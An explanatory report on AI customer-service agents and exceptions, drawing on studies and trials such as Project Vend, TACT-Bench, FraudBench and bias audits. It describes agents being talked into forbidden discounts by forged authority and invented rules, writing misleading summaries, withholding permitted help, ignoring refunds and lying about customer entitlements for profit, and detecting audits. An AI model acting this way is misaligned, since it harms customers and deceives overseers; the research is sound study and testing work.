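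The agents offered money early. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the story. GPT-4o mini did so in 63%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the two best models in the test, waited longer but still made an offer within two replies in 79% of conversations.

The agents were weak at asking questions, not simply too generous. When Ng and colleagues gave them the whole story at the start, they handled complaints better and paid out somewhat more. Most models also offered more for serious failures than for minor ones, so they could judge to some extent what a complaint was worth. An agent that offers the coat customer a refund as soon as she mentions a hospital may be right, but it hasn't asked when she was there.

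Agents that offered customers more money didn't always score higher for service. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5 while offering 15% less, and Qwen3-32B offered 40% more than DeepSeek but scored lower. GPT-5 scored every agent, including itself, on how fairly the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process and how suitable the remedy was.

Written procedures helped every model the researchers tried them on. GPT-5's average score rose from 3.45 to 3.92 out of 5. Examples of past cases helped less, and giving the models both removed most of the benefit, possibly because the models reconciled the two poorly. Training on good conversations and on comparisons between better and worse replies raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 2.95 to 3.58, while its spending on goodwill fell by almost half.

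So this weakness seems fixable. But the study didn't compare the agents with human staff, and its simulated customers all had real grievances, so an agent was never wrong to believe them. The scenarios also left out the companies' full policy manuals. They tested whether agents could compensate people sensibly. That is similar to making good exceptions but easier, because the agent doesn't have to weigh the customer's case against a rule.

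### When one exception leads to another

It seems natural to let an agent learn from past decisions, as staff and courts do, but it is hard to work out which features of an earlier case mattered.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, gave models queues of ten requests to process. Some queues contained refund requests, and others involved deleting files and software packages. In the refund queues, any refund above the agent's limit needed a manager's approval. The seventh refund was over the limit and had no approval. These queues differed only in the third request. In half of them, it was a refund over the limit with a named manager's approval, so the agent was right to pay it. In the other half, it was an ordinary refund.

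All 13 models were more likely to get the later request wrong after correctly paying out or deleting the first time, although the difference was tiny for some. The worst, Nemotron-3.5, wrongly approved the forbidden request in 5% of the queues with an ordinary third item and in 53% of those where the third item was rightly approved. Qwen3.5-9B went from 1 mistake in 192 to 45. The closer the two refunds were in size, the more often the models went wrong. Some models then wrote summaries that attributed the earlier request's approval to the later one, so a manager who read only the summary would not have noticed the mistake.

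When the researchers wrote each item's status beside it, at least 87% of the effect disappeared. The models could apply the rule, but they had been copying their earlier action without checking whether the new case qualified. Tian and colleagues nearly eliminated the mistakes in the models they trained by using pairs of similar cases, one allowed and one forbidden.

All 13 models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and most companies would probably use a stronger model for refunds. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the least affected, made only 17 mistakes in 1,536 queues after a correct approval, and none when there was no such approval. But stronger models have other problems with past cases.

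*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 65 refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under policies adapted from real companies and the American tax authority. With each request, the researchers showed the model three nearly identical past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 39 points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong cut the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also followed the recorded decisions, but the researchers found no such effect in GPT-6.1 Terra or in the two largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

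The facts of the past cases still influenced those three. When the researchers removed the decisions and showed only the facts, all six Claude and GPT models approved requests less often alongside strong past cases than alongside weak ones, by 13 to 41 percentage points. One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek approved it all six times when the other cases were weak, such as a shower head that sprayed to one side, and refused it all six times when they were strong, such as having no running water at all.

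A shop that showed its agent a log of past exceptions could see the same effect. The agent might refuse a customer who missed the deadline because of flu if the log was full of people recovering from surgery, but grant the same customer an exception if it was full of people who forgot.

Some agents also write notes for themselves and read them in later conversations. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents during minor coding chores that they needn't keep asking for confirmation. The agents often wrote this down as a general rule, such as that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". A person with common sense would have applied the permission only to similar chores. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said.

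The researchers then gave the notes to fresh copies of the same models and assigned them much more serious tasks, such as approving payments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66% to 81% of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, both did so less than 1% of the time. Replacing the notes with a full transcript of the earlier conversation usually reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because the models could also overgeneralize from an accurate record.

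A service agent could gradually turn one exception into a general rule. "Accepted a return on day 33 after a hospital stay, coat unworn" might become "accept late returns for medical reasons", and then "accept late returns if the customer has a reason". Nobody at the shop would have approved the last version, and the agent would apply it to every customer.

Customers' reactions could make this worse. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted misleading notes in agents' memories in seven fields, including customer service, and simulated users who praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The share of Llama 3.3 70B's answers that followed the bad lesson rose from 83% to 90% over three rounds with this feedback, but stayed at just over 80% without it. Customers rarely give a bad rating to an agent that has just refunded them, so an agent that learns from ratings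 will tend to remember its leniency as success.

### Whose judgement should count

All these tests compare the models' answers with right answers, which they get in different ways. In principle, the right answer is what the company would have decided had it known the facts. But head office has never considered most of the cases, so the company needs a practical substitute.

DiSorbo and colleagues asked ordinary people to judge the cases. Their answers are cheap to collect and give a fair idea of what customers will find reasonable. But survey participants lose nothing by being generous with a company's money, and they haven't heard the hospital story again and again, as staff may have. The researchers note that professionals might stick closer to policy. People also disagree a lot. With 59.6% in favour of the delivery just outside the limit, two people picked at random would agree only 52%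 of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Careful readers of a real policy also disagree about what it allows. For *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 return requests that depend on unclear parts of Amazon's policy, such as what counts as "unused". When two people listed the plausible outcomes for ten of the requests, their lists differed substantially. Four models handled the same requests, and decisions by the same model in repeated conversations matched more often than decisions by different models. A company that switches models may therefore change its returns policy in practice without intending to. The models also gave better outcomes to outgoing or anxious customers than to agreeable ones, which no sensible standard would support.

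Experienced staff know what abuse looks like and what a refund costs, so they are a better guide than the public to which cases deserve an exception. But they rarely find out whether the customers' stories they believed were true. The hiring managers who relied most on their own judgement chose worse recruits. A model trained on one clerk's decisions would also learn her biases. It would help if several staff decided the same cases separately, with the facts already confirmed. Where they disagree, head office can decide and add the answer to the policy.

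Later outcomes are the least subjective standard. The shop can check whether there was a hospital stay, whether it resold the coat and whether the customer came back. But it sees what happens after an exception only when it makes one, so it never learns about the good customers it turned away. It could fix this by granting a small random share of the low-cost requests that the agent would have refused. A business also has to choose the right outcomes to measure. Future sales alone would justify an improper refund to a clerk's cousin, who is very likely to come back, but not letting a man change his flight to see his dying father, since he may never fly with the airline again.

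For most shops, the best approach is probably to use outcomes to establish the facts and a panel of staff to decide whether those facts justify an exception. The shop can then test a model on pairs of requests that differ in one detail. The model's answer should change if that detail is decisive, such as whether the hospital stay covered the deadline, but not if it is irrelevant, such as how upset the customer sounds or which cases the agent handled earlier. The shop should count wrong refusals and wrong refunds separately, because a single score would hide which error the model makes more often.

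## How often AI agents are talked into exceptions

A model that judges such pairs correctly in a test may still get them wrong when a customer argues with it. Customers can plead, change their story, claim someone has already approved the request, or just keep asking. The closest thing to a field test of how AI agents handle this is a small shop in an Anthropic lunchroom, where the customers worked for Anthropic, which also made the model.

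### A shop in a lunchroom

In 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop made up of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could otherwise charge what it liked, so giving a discount broke no rule.

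Employees talked the agent into giving out numerous discount codes, and many other customers then used those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when nearly all the customers were Anthropic staff. The agent agreed and announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

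Persuasion was only part of the reason the shop lost money. Its steepest loss came from metal cubes, which the agent sold for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking its costs. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. That could explain the discounts, but presumably not why the agent passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

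Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers AI agents running seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with six models and more than 500 users. The agents often gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. One invented a promotion and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Reminding an agent of its profit goal helped, but someone had to notice that it needed reminding. On most days, users at each office tried to trick the agents several times, far more often than a coat shop's customers would.

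### An AI manager with the same blind spots

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shopkeeper ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and could always see what it had paid for each item. It also had a manager, a second AI agent that set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently.

After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But while the manager denied more than a hundred requests for leniency, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, so some of the leniency had only shifted from discounts to forms that gave up an item's full price instead of part of it.

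The shop began to make money, though Anthropic thinks this may have been despite the manager. One of the most useful changes was requiring the shopkeeper to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Better instructions also reduced unwise discounts, and employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. Because these changes happened together, nobody can tell how much of the 80% fall the manager caused.

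Approving eight requests in nine can be reasonable if the clerk passes on only good cases. But Anthropic found that this manager shared many of the shopkeeper's deficiencies, and attributes this to both running on the same underlying model. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

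A second approver helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a shopkeeper agent would accept 30% of undeserved requests, and so would its manager. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% of undeserved requests get past both, but if they fall for exactly the same stories, 30% still do. Two copies of one model are likely to be closer to the second case, because they have the same training. In Project Vend, the manager also received the requests from a shopkeeper that the customer had already persuaded.

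### Seventy journalists and a vending machine

In November 2025, Anthropic let outsiders try to trick the AI shopkeeper, because employees were trying less often by then. A machine ran for three weeks in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern, who looked after it, wrote about the trial for the paper, and the Greek newspaper To Vima carried her report.

The first version of the agent used an older model, Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules strictly while only a few colleagues were in the chat, but began to give way when nearly 70 journalists joined and negotiated with it. It announced a day-long free-for-all after one reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it. Another reporter falsely told it that a company rule required it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them away. By then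 it was more than $1,000 in the red, although the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

The agent started with $1,000 and permission to spend up to $80 per purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. That limit could not stop it from giving away stock it already had.

After a week, Sonnet 4.5 took over as shopkeeper, supervised by an AI manager. For a while, Sonnet refused requests for lower prices. Then a reporter produced forged documents saying that the company's board had suspended the manager's authority and stopped charging for anything. The manager discussed this with Sonnet and accepted the board's supposed decision, and everything was free again.

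The newsroom trial shows that determined people could defeat both versions, but not how often ordinary customers would. The journalists were playing a game, they had weeks to play it, and Anthropic said the model had fewer safeguards than those it offers to customers. Calculating a success rate would also require a count of the requests that the agents refused, not just a collection of successful tricks.

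A more recent Andon Labs agent resisted manipulation better. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break "Vendo", which was buying supplies for the people attending. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter saying that its instructions had official approval. Its refusal to buy firearms is little evidence that it would refuse discounts, because the lunchroom agent had also refused to supply harmful goods while it was giving away snacks. Its rejection of the letter is more encouraging, since forged authority had fooled the newsroom's shopkeeper and its manager, but this was only one letter. Vendo also lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made.

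### Honest and dishonest customers in a simulated shop

Simulations can supply the rates that these trials lack. For *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a simulated shop in which an AI agent has 33 tools and a written policy. A second model, usually GPT-5.6 Sol, plays a customer who wants something the policy explicitly forbids. The customer cannot see the policy, but it has a plausible story and adapts to the agent's replies. The researchers wrote 17 kinds of forbidden request, such as a return after the deadline, and made nine versions of each by changing details like names and orders.

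Every dishonest request has at least one honest counterpart. In one pair, the dishonest customer wants a refund paid to a new gift card at an outside email address without the required approval, while the honest customer wants hers paid to a gift card already on her account. An agent that refused everybody would fail on the honest requests.

A dishonest conversation counts as a failure if the agent does something forbidden or if the shop's records end up wrong. Where the policy allows another remedy, the simulated customer gives up on the forbidden request and asks for that instead, and the agent must provide it. The overall failure rate therefore includes conversations in which the agent resisted the manipulation but withheld help it should have given, and these made up more than half of all failures.

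| Model | All failures | Forbidden or unauthorised action | Permitted help withheld | All failures when an honest request came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.2% | 6.0% | 22.1% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33.6% | 13.4% | 20.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 12.4% | 23.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.5% | 23.5% | 19.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 63.9% |
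| Mistral-Large-3 | 48.4% | 24.8% | 23.5% | 63.7% |
| Average | 39.3% | 17.3% | 22.0% | 56.3% |

The rate of forbidden or unauthorised actions comes closest to measuring how often a customer talks an agent into an undeserved exception. That rate varied fourfold across the six models, though all of them withheld help that the rules allowed about equally often. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

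These rates also depend on the customer's tactics. When the simulated customer had the same aim and facts but no prepared tactics, the average overall failure rate was 20%, compared with 39.3% when tactics were prepared. The test covered only 17 kinds of request, so a different selection could have given quite different results. The reported 95% interval for the 39.3% average is 24% to 55%.

On average, the models failed in 48% of the conversations about late returns, but never when the customer wanted to return an item from a final sale. When the customer wanted to change the contact details used to recover an account, they failed 93% of the time. (These figures include help wrongly withheld.)

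How much this matters depends on how much a mistake costs. In the coat shop example, with 100 late returns a month, an agent that accepted 48 of the 60 deserving requests could also accept 30 of the 40 undeserving ones and still earn the shop slightly more than abolishing the deadline would. In the account reset example, the shop had to turn away more than 95% of impostors to break even. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six models, avoided forbidden actions in 94% of its conversations, but across all kinds of requests, not just the account changes that the models handled badly.

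The agents in these tests were not allowed to make exceptions, yet they sometimes granted requests that the policy plainly prohibited. An agent that is allowed to accept a late return for a good reason can't refuse one just by saying that the policy doesn't allow it, so it may well give in more often than the agents in the table did.

### A favour after an honest request

The last column of the table comes from a second version of the test, in which the customer first makes a legitimate, unrelated request, such as naming an authorised person to collect an order, and then makes the forbidden request in the same conversation. The overall failure rate rose for all six models, by 17 percentage points on average.

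Hashemi Rad and colleagues think the honest request builds trust, and they checked some other explanations. Conversations of similar length without an earlier honest request did not produce more failures, so length alone was not the cause. Resending the whole policy before the forbidden request made no difference, which suggests that the agents had not simply lost track of it.

But three of the 17 kinds of request account for two-thirds of the increase. Failures on requests for a promotional credit after a purchase rose from 7% to 91%, while failures on late returns fell slightly, from 48% to 46%. The researchers wrote the original dishonest tasks by hand but used GPT-5.6 Sol to write the two-part versions, including the customer's instructions and the shop's records, so some of the largest jumps may reflect differences in how the tasks were written.

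If the effect is real, a company can't protect itself by watching for customers who behave suspiciously from the start. It also can't treat a pleasant, successful first request as evidence that the second is honest, because a dishonest customer can easily make a first request like that.

### What two defences achieved

The researchers then tried two ways of checking an agent's actions before they take effect. Tool-Guard is a set of fixed checks in code, based on the shop's policy. Policy-Guard is a second model that reads the policy, the whole conversation and the agent's proposed action, then works through a checklist for that action.

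Tool-Guard reduced the overall failure rate from 39.3% to 30.9%, and Policy-Guard reduced it to 29.9%. Both defences more than halved forbidden and unauthorised actions, from 17.3% of conversations to 8.4% and 6.6% respectively, which is the more relevant result for a company that mainly fears undeserved exceptions. The overall rate stayed high because neither defence stopped agents from withholding permitted help.

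In 8% of conversations with honest customers, the second model, Policy-Guard, blocked a permitted action and never let it through. Tool-Guard blocked no permitted actions, but it had no access to the conversation, so it missed violations that depended on what the customer had said. Policy-Guard still seems to have done a better job than Project Vend's manager. Both were models checking on an agent, but Policy-Guard had a written list of conditions to check, while the manager was deciding whether to be generous.

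### Fraud against a simulated bank

Customers have more to gain from talking a banking agent into an exception. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) adapted the simulated bank from the τ-bench family and tested four agents on 107 fraud attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash handled 64.5% of them safely, Nemotron-3 Ultra 57.9%, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 53.3% and GPT-OSS-120B 49.5%.

The agents were fairly good at withstanding open pressure, such as false urgency or a false claim of authority. The four agents together were safe in 27 of 36 such attempts. They did much worse when the request looked like ordinary banking, and were safe in only 5 of 36 cases involving "money mules", people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. They were safe in 16 of 36 cases in which a genuine customer disputed a charge that the account records showed to be valid. These cases are probably the closest match to someone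 lying to a shop to get a refund. Some attacks also took several steps, so that the last request looked harmless unless the agent considered what had happened earlier. The agents handled 25 of 68 of these safely.

To be scored "safe", an agent usually had to recognise the warning sign as well as refuse. If it passed the case to a person, it had to give the right reason. An agent could therefore prevent a theft and still fail, so a score of 50% does not mean that half the thefts succeeded.

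But some scores could also be too high. GPT-5.4 Nano, the same small model that played the callers, graded the conversations by reading them, and nobody checked the bank's records for actions the grader had missed. Each agent attempted each task once, so any of the four scores could easily be off by nine points by chance. The agents received the relevant policy documents automatically. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them itself, its score fell to 51.0%.

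These runs included no legitimate requests, which is their most important gap. A bank could choose the agent with the highest score and then find that it also turns away people trying to access their own money. Pai and Xian call the results preliminary and plan repeated trials that include legitimate requests.

### Why models refuse a cent and give away a PlayStation

In the exceptions study, models refused to spend one cent over a friend's limit on flour, yet similar systems emptied a vending machine because someone asked persistently. Their different jobs partly explain this. The flour buyer had a fixed limit, while the agent running the vending machine could set any price and had only a general goal of making money. But agents also gave discounts after being told not to, so the difference in jobs can't be the whole explanation.

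The number of chances a model has to say yes may explain much of the rest. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving way each time a customer asks. In a test with single questions, it would refuse 99% of the time and look rigid. Over 140 messages, it would have about a 75% chance of giving way at least once, and a customer who has received a refund has no need to ask again. This calculation treats replies as independent, which real ones are not, but even without independence a model can look rigid in one kind of test and weak in the other without any change in how it responds to each message.

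A customer can also mislead the model during a conversation. In the flour scenario, the model had information showing that the price was over the limit, and nothing could change that. The newsroom's agents were told about a company rule and a board decision that did not exist. The first agent cut its prices to zero because it was following the invented rule. Rigidity can therefore make an agent easy to manipulate, because an agent that follows rules to the letter may also follow one the customer has made up. A good clerk would want to know where the new rule came from and why a shop would want to stop charging.

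Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the newsroom's agent may have failed because conversation had filled its context window, the text a model can take in at once, and crowded out its instructions. The control conversations in TACT-Bench are evidence against length as a general explanation. But they had about a dozen customer messages, while the newsroom's went on for weeks, so length could still explain the newsroom agent's failure.

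A company that tries to make its agent less generous by telling it to maximise profit may get one that refuses customers what they are owed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) describes an Andon Labs simulation in which models ran competing vending businesses and tried to make more money than their rivals. Over six runs, Claude Opus 5 paid a total of $8.54 in refunds, compared with $655 from GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty. A related simulation, Vending-Bench 2, ranks models by their money at the end of a simulated year, according to Epoch AI, so a refund lowers a model's score unless it brings in later sales.

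The two faults can also appear in the same conversation. An agent may refuse several times and then give in on the ninth request, which rewards a liar for persisting, while an honest customer who accepted the first refusal doesn't get the exception. Or it may keep refusing the exception and then refuse the permitted remedy too, as the models in TACT-Bench did about a fifth of the time. Testing each request only once would miss both problems.

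### What a comparison with human staff would need

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that after a year he doubted humans could run the lunchroom machine much better than AI does. He gave no figures, and he was talking about the business as a whole, not about resisting customers who lie.

Comparing the simulated conversations with the SIM-swap study does not show whether people or models are easier to fool. In the simulations, 17% of conversations ended in a forbidden action, after simulated customers tailored their stories and kept pushing. Callers in the SIM-swap study succeeded 39 times out of 50, but they put little pressure on anyone and mostly got through because the phone companies' checks were poor.

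To compare AI agents with human staff fairly, a contact centre could send the same text chats to an AI agent and to trained staff, give them the same policy, tools and permission to make exceptions, and mix testers' dishonest requests in with honest ones. Staff would have to agree to occasional tests without knowing which chats they were, since people who expect a trick are harder to fool. The centre would then count how many deserved and undeserved requests each group granted, and what the mistakes cost. To tell a 10% rate of undeserved exceptions from a 15% rate reliably, it would need about 700 dishonest chats in each group.

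The test would also have to let testers come back after the first chat, or it would miss two differences between clerks and AI agents. A clerk may recognise someone who tried a different story yesterday, or warn a colleague. An AI agent can do this only if the company keeps a record of refused requests and shows it to the agent. But an agent doesn't get tired at the end of a shift or give in because a queue is forming.

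Even then, the company would need to know how many of its real customers lie. It can't estimate that from the newsroom or the bank simulation, because nearly everyone in the newsroom was trying to get free snacks from the machine, and every case in the simulation involved fraud. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Andon Labs now runs a public shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna sets the prices. Records of what ordinary shoppers ask Luna for, and how often it agrees, would be more useful to a coat shop than another newsroom test.

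## Equal treatment and legal responsibility

An agent can make many good exceptions and still treat customers unequally. Suppose the coat shop gets 60 deserving late returns each month, 30 from each of two groups of customers, and the agent accepts 48 of them. It might accept 29 from one group and 19 from the other, and the total would be the same as if it had accepted 24 from each. Human staff can treat customers unequally in the same way, and some of the clearest evidence comes from bus drivers.

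### Who receives human leniency

Mujcic and Frijters (2021), in *The Colour of a Free Ride*, sent test customers onto public buses in Queensland, Australia. Each tester showed the driver a travel card that would not pay for the trip and asked for a free ride to a particular stop. Over 1,552 attempts, drivers let white testers ride 72% of the time and black testers 36% of the time. The bus company's rules mostly discouraged free rides, according to Warwick Business School, so drivers were probably breaking the rules in many of these cases.

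*Still Not Allowed on the Bus* (Mujcic and Frijters, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, reports that drivers let Indian testers ride free 51% of the time and Asian testers, who were mostly Chinese, 73% of the time. Clothes mattered too. In army uniform, white testers got a free ride 97% of the time and black testers 77%. Black testers in business clothes did about as well as white testers in casual ones.

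All the testers made the same request, so the drivers were not responding to better or worse reasons. In Warwick Business School's *That's not fare*, Mujcic suggests that drivers had a few seconds to decide and used skin colour to guess who was telling the truth. The 2013 paper reported that drivers favoured their own ethnic group, but the later accounts report no evidence of this. If the later accounts are right, a more diverse workforce would not have solved the problem.

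Yet when the researchers showed drivers photographs of the testers, 86% said they would let the black tester ride. The 2013 paper calls these answers dishonest, though some drivers may have sincerely misjudged themselves. Either way, a company can't find out whether its staff treat customers equally by asking the staff.

Complaints won't reveal the problem either, because a free ride leaves no record and a passenger who has to get off rarely learns that the driver let someone else stay on. As remedies, Mujcic considers forbidding free rides or running regular audits like this experiment. A ban would achieve equality only by taking free rides away. Of 100 white and 100 black passengers with the same story, 108 would lose one.

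Bias can also affect whether a company replies to a customer at all. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* (Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, 2022) examined more than 57,000 complaints to major American airlines on Twitter, where staff could see customers' profile pictures. According to the University of Pittsburgh, Black customers were 12% less likely than similar white customers to get a reply. The study found no such gap for Asian or Hispanic customers.

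This was not an experiment, so the black and white customers may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But the gap disappeared when there was no picture to reveal the customer's race, which makes other explanations less likely. *Racial Bias in Customer Service* recommends that companies hide customers' pictures from staff.

### Whether a model treats customers more equally

Even without a picture of the customer's face, an AI agent in a text chat sees how she writes, and often her name, and both can suggest her race, age or education.

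*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the closest test to a refund decision. It used complaints about financial companies from an American government database. Two language models, told to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education levels and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get nothing, some help other than money, or money. In the final test, on 1,000 complaints, those written in styles that suggested an older, better-educated or wealthier writer got slightly better results, but no gap in the share of customers who got money was larger than half a percentage point.

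GPT-4o mini showed the largest gap, giving money to writers with a high-school style about 5% less often than to writers with a college style. That gap is small, though the systems awarded money in only about a tenth of cases.

Individual customers had more reason to worry. Priest compared differently worded versions of the same complaint and found that the systems made different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of pairs, depending on the system. Giving out the same number of awards at random would have produced different decisions in 16% to 20% of pairs. The facts therefore mattered much more than the wording, but the wording still decided the outcome for some customers. Most of this variation was unrelated to the type of person the writing style suggested, so a company that compared only group averages would have missed it.

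Some rewrites accidentally changed a fact, which could explain part of the inconsistency. Two other models checked a sample, and one flagged an important change in 3.3% of rewrites and the other in 11.7%. The inconsistency was almost as large among the rewrites that neither model flagged.

A possible remedy is to rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before the system decides. This cut GPT-4o mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%, but it reversed two of the gaps in another system and did not clearly make individual decisions more consistent.

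Names seem to have little effect on newer models' decisions, at least in written applications. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, credit files and medical cases that differed only in the person's name. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a statistically reliable difference. They could not rule out small effects and did not test refunds.

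These results don't show that a model would treat black customers equally in a conversation. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment with 14.8 million prompts in which different signals that a person belonged to the same group had only partly overlapping effects on models' answers. So a model's answers may change with a customer's dialect even if they don't change with the customer's name.

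Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, had real people use a GPT-4o agent in the original τ-bench shop. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks correctly for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was about 19 percentage points, but that comparison included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

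Nobody in that study asked for a favour, because τ-bench tasks don't allow for one. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may understand more people. But a shop that checks only whether its agent's exceptions are fair could miss a larger unfairness in its ordinary service. A customer whom the agent misunderstands may never get to explain why her coat is late.

### One model for every customer

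Leaving out the verb "to be", as speakers of African American and Singaporean English often do, caused many of the failures in an audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) reports that Rufus answered 6% of product questions wrongly when they included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", and 69% when they did not. Instead of answering the questions without the verb, it searched for other products.

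A clerk who misunderstood such questions would affect only her own customers, and they could ask one of her colleagues instead. Rufus gave the same answer whenever the researchers repeated a question, so asking again wouldn't have helped. Many companies also build their agents on the same few models, so a customer whom one shop's agent treats badly may get the same treatment at the next shop.

Bias can enter a model during training. Developers often teach a model which answers people prefer by using a second model, called a reward model, to score possible answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American Language, and that they matched people's preferences on such text four percentage points less often on average.

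Switching models can also change how generous a company is to all its customers. When Ng and colleagues simulated retail complaints, Qwen3-32B offered customers almost four times as much goodwill on average as Llama 3.3 70B did.

A large human workforce is not necessarily fairer. The bus experiment suggests that many staff can share the same bias, in which case their biases don't cancel out. A company would struggle to change hundreds of people's snap judgements, whereas Amazon could help every customer who leaves out the verb by fixing one system.

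A model is also much easier to audit than a workforce. A tester can send it the same request twice, changing only the customer's name or dialect, and be sure that the first request doesn't affect the second answer. She can do this thousands of times without hiring actors. If an agent accepts about half of all late returns, she needs around 10,000 requests from each of two groups to reliably detect a gap of two percentage points. The bus experiment's 1,552 boardings were easily enough to detect a gap of 36 points, but too few to detect a gap of two points.

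However, models can detect an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models several applications that were identical except for a name and later asked what the request had been for, the models called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the figure fell to 2%. A company should therefore make its tests look like ordinary customer requests, or it may learn only how the model behaves when it detects a test, as with the drivers looking at photographs. It also has to repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or its instructions.

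### Customers who do not ask

Everyone in the bus experiment asked for a free ride. In real life, many people assume a rule is final and never ask, so an agent can treat every request equally and still mostly help people confident enough to ask.

Suppose 200 of the coat shop's customers miss the deadline each month for good reasons, but only 60 of them contact the shop. If the agent accepts 48 of those requests, it helps 80% of the deserving customers who ask, but only 24% of all deserving customers. The shop can't work out the lower figure from its records of requests, because the other 140 people don't appear in them.

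Asking isn't always enough either. In the ambiguous Amazon returns that Borkakoty and colleagues simulated, agreeable customers did worse than outgoing or anxious ones.

An AI agent could reduce the advantage of confident customers by offering exceptions to people who haven't asked for them. If a customer asks how returns work and her coat is three days past the return deadline, the agent could check her record and offer to take it back. A clerk could do the same, but might not have time to look up every customer. The shop would have to budget for this, because making an exception for all 200 deserving customers costs more than making it for the 48 who ask and succeed.

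### Discretion used against customers

In the cases so far, the agent gave customers more than the policy allows. But an agent told to make money may give them less, as Claude Opus 5 did when it paid almost no refunds in the vending simulation.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on 112 cases that the researchers wrote. The cases covered eight kinds of customer service, such as airline refunds, rental deposits and health-insurance claims. In 64 of them, a law or a retailer's published policy entitled the customer to what she wanted. For example, a shop owes a customer a refund to her card but would rather give her store credit, which keeps the money in the business.

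Before each conversation, the researchers had the model identify what the customer was entitled to. The model then talked to a simulated customer. Its private instructions gave the company's financial goal but never told it to lie. The researchers counted only the cases in which the model had identified the entitlement correctly, so ignorance of the entitlement could not explain a false denial.

On average, the models made a false claim in about a quarter of these conversations. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never did, Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did about 53% of the time. Without the financial goal, the rate was at most about 2% for the models with reported results, so the pressure to save money evidently caused most of the lying. When the researchers explicitly told the models to deny the customer what she was entitled to and invent a reason, the average rose to 69%, though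 GPT-5.5 still never lied.

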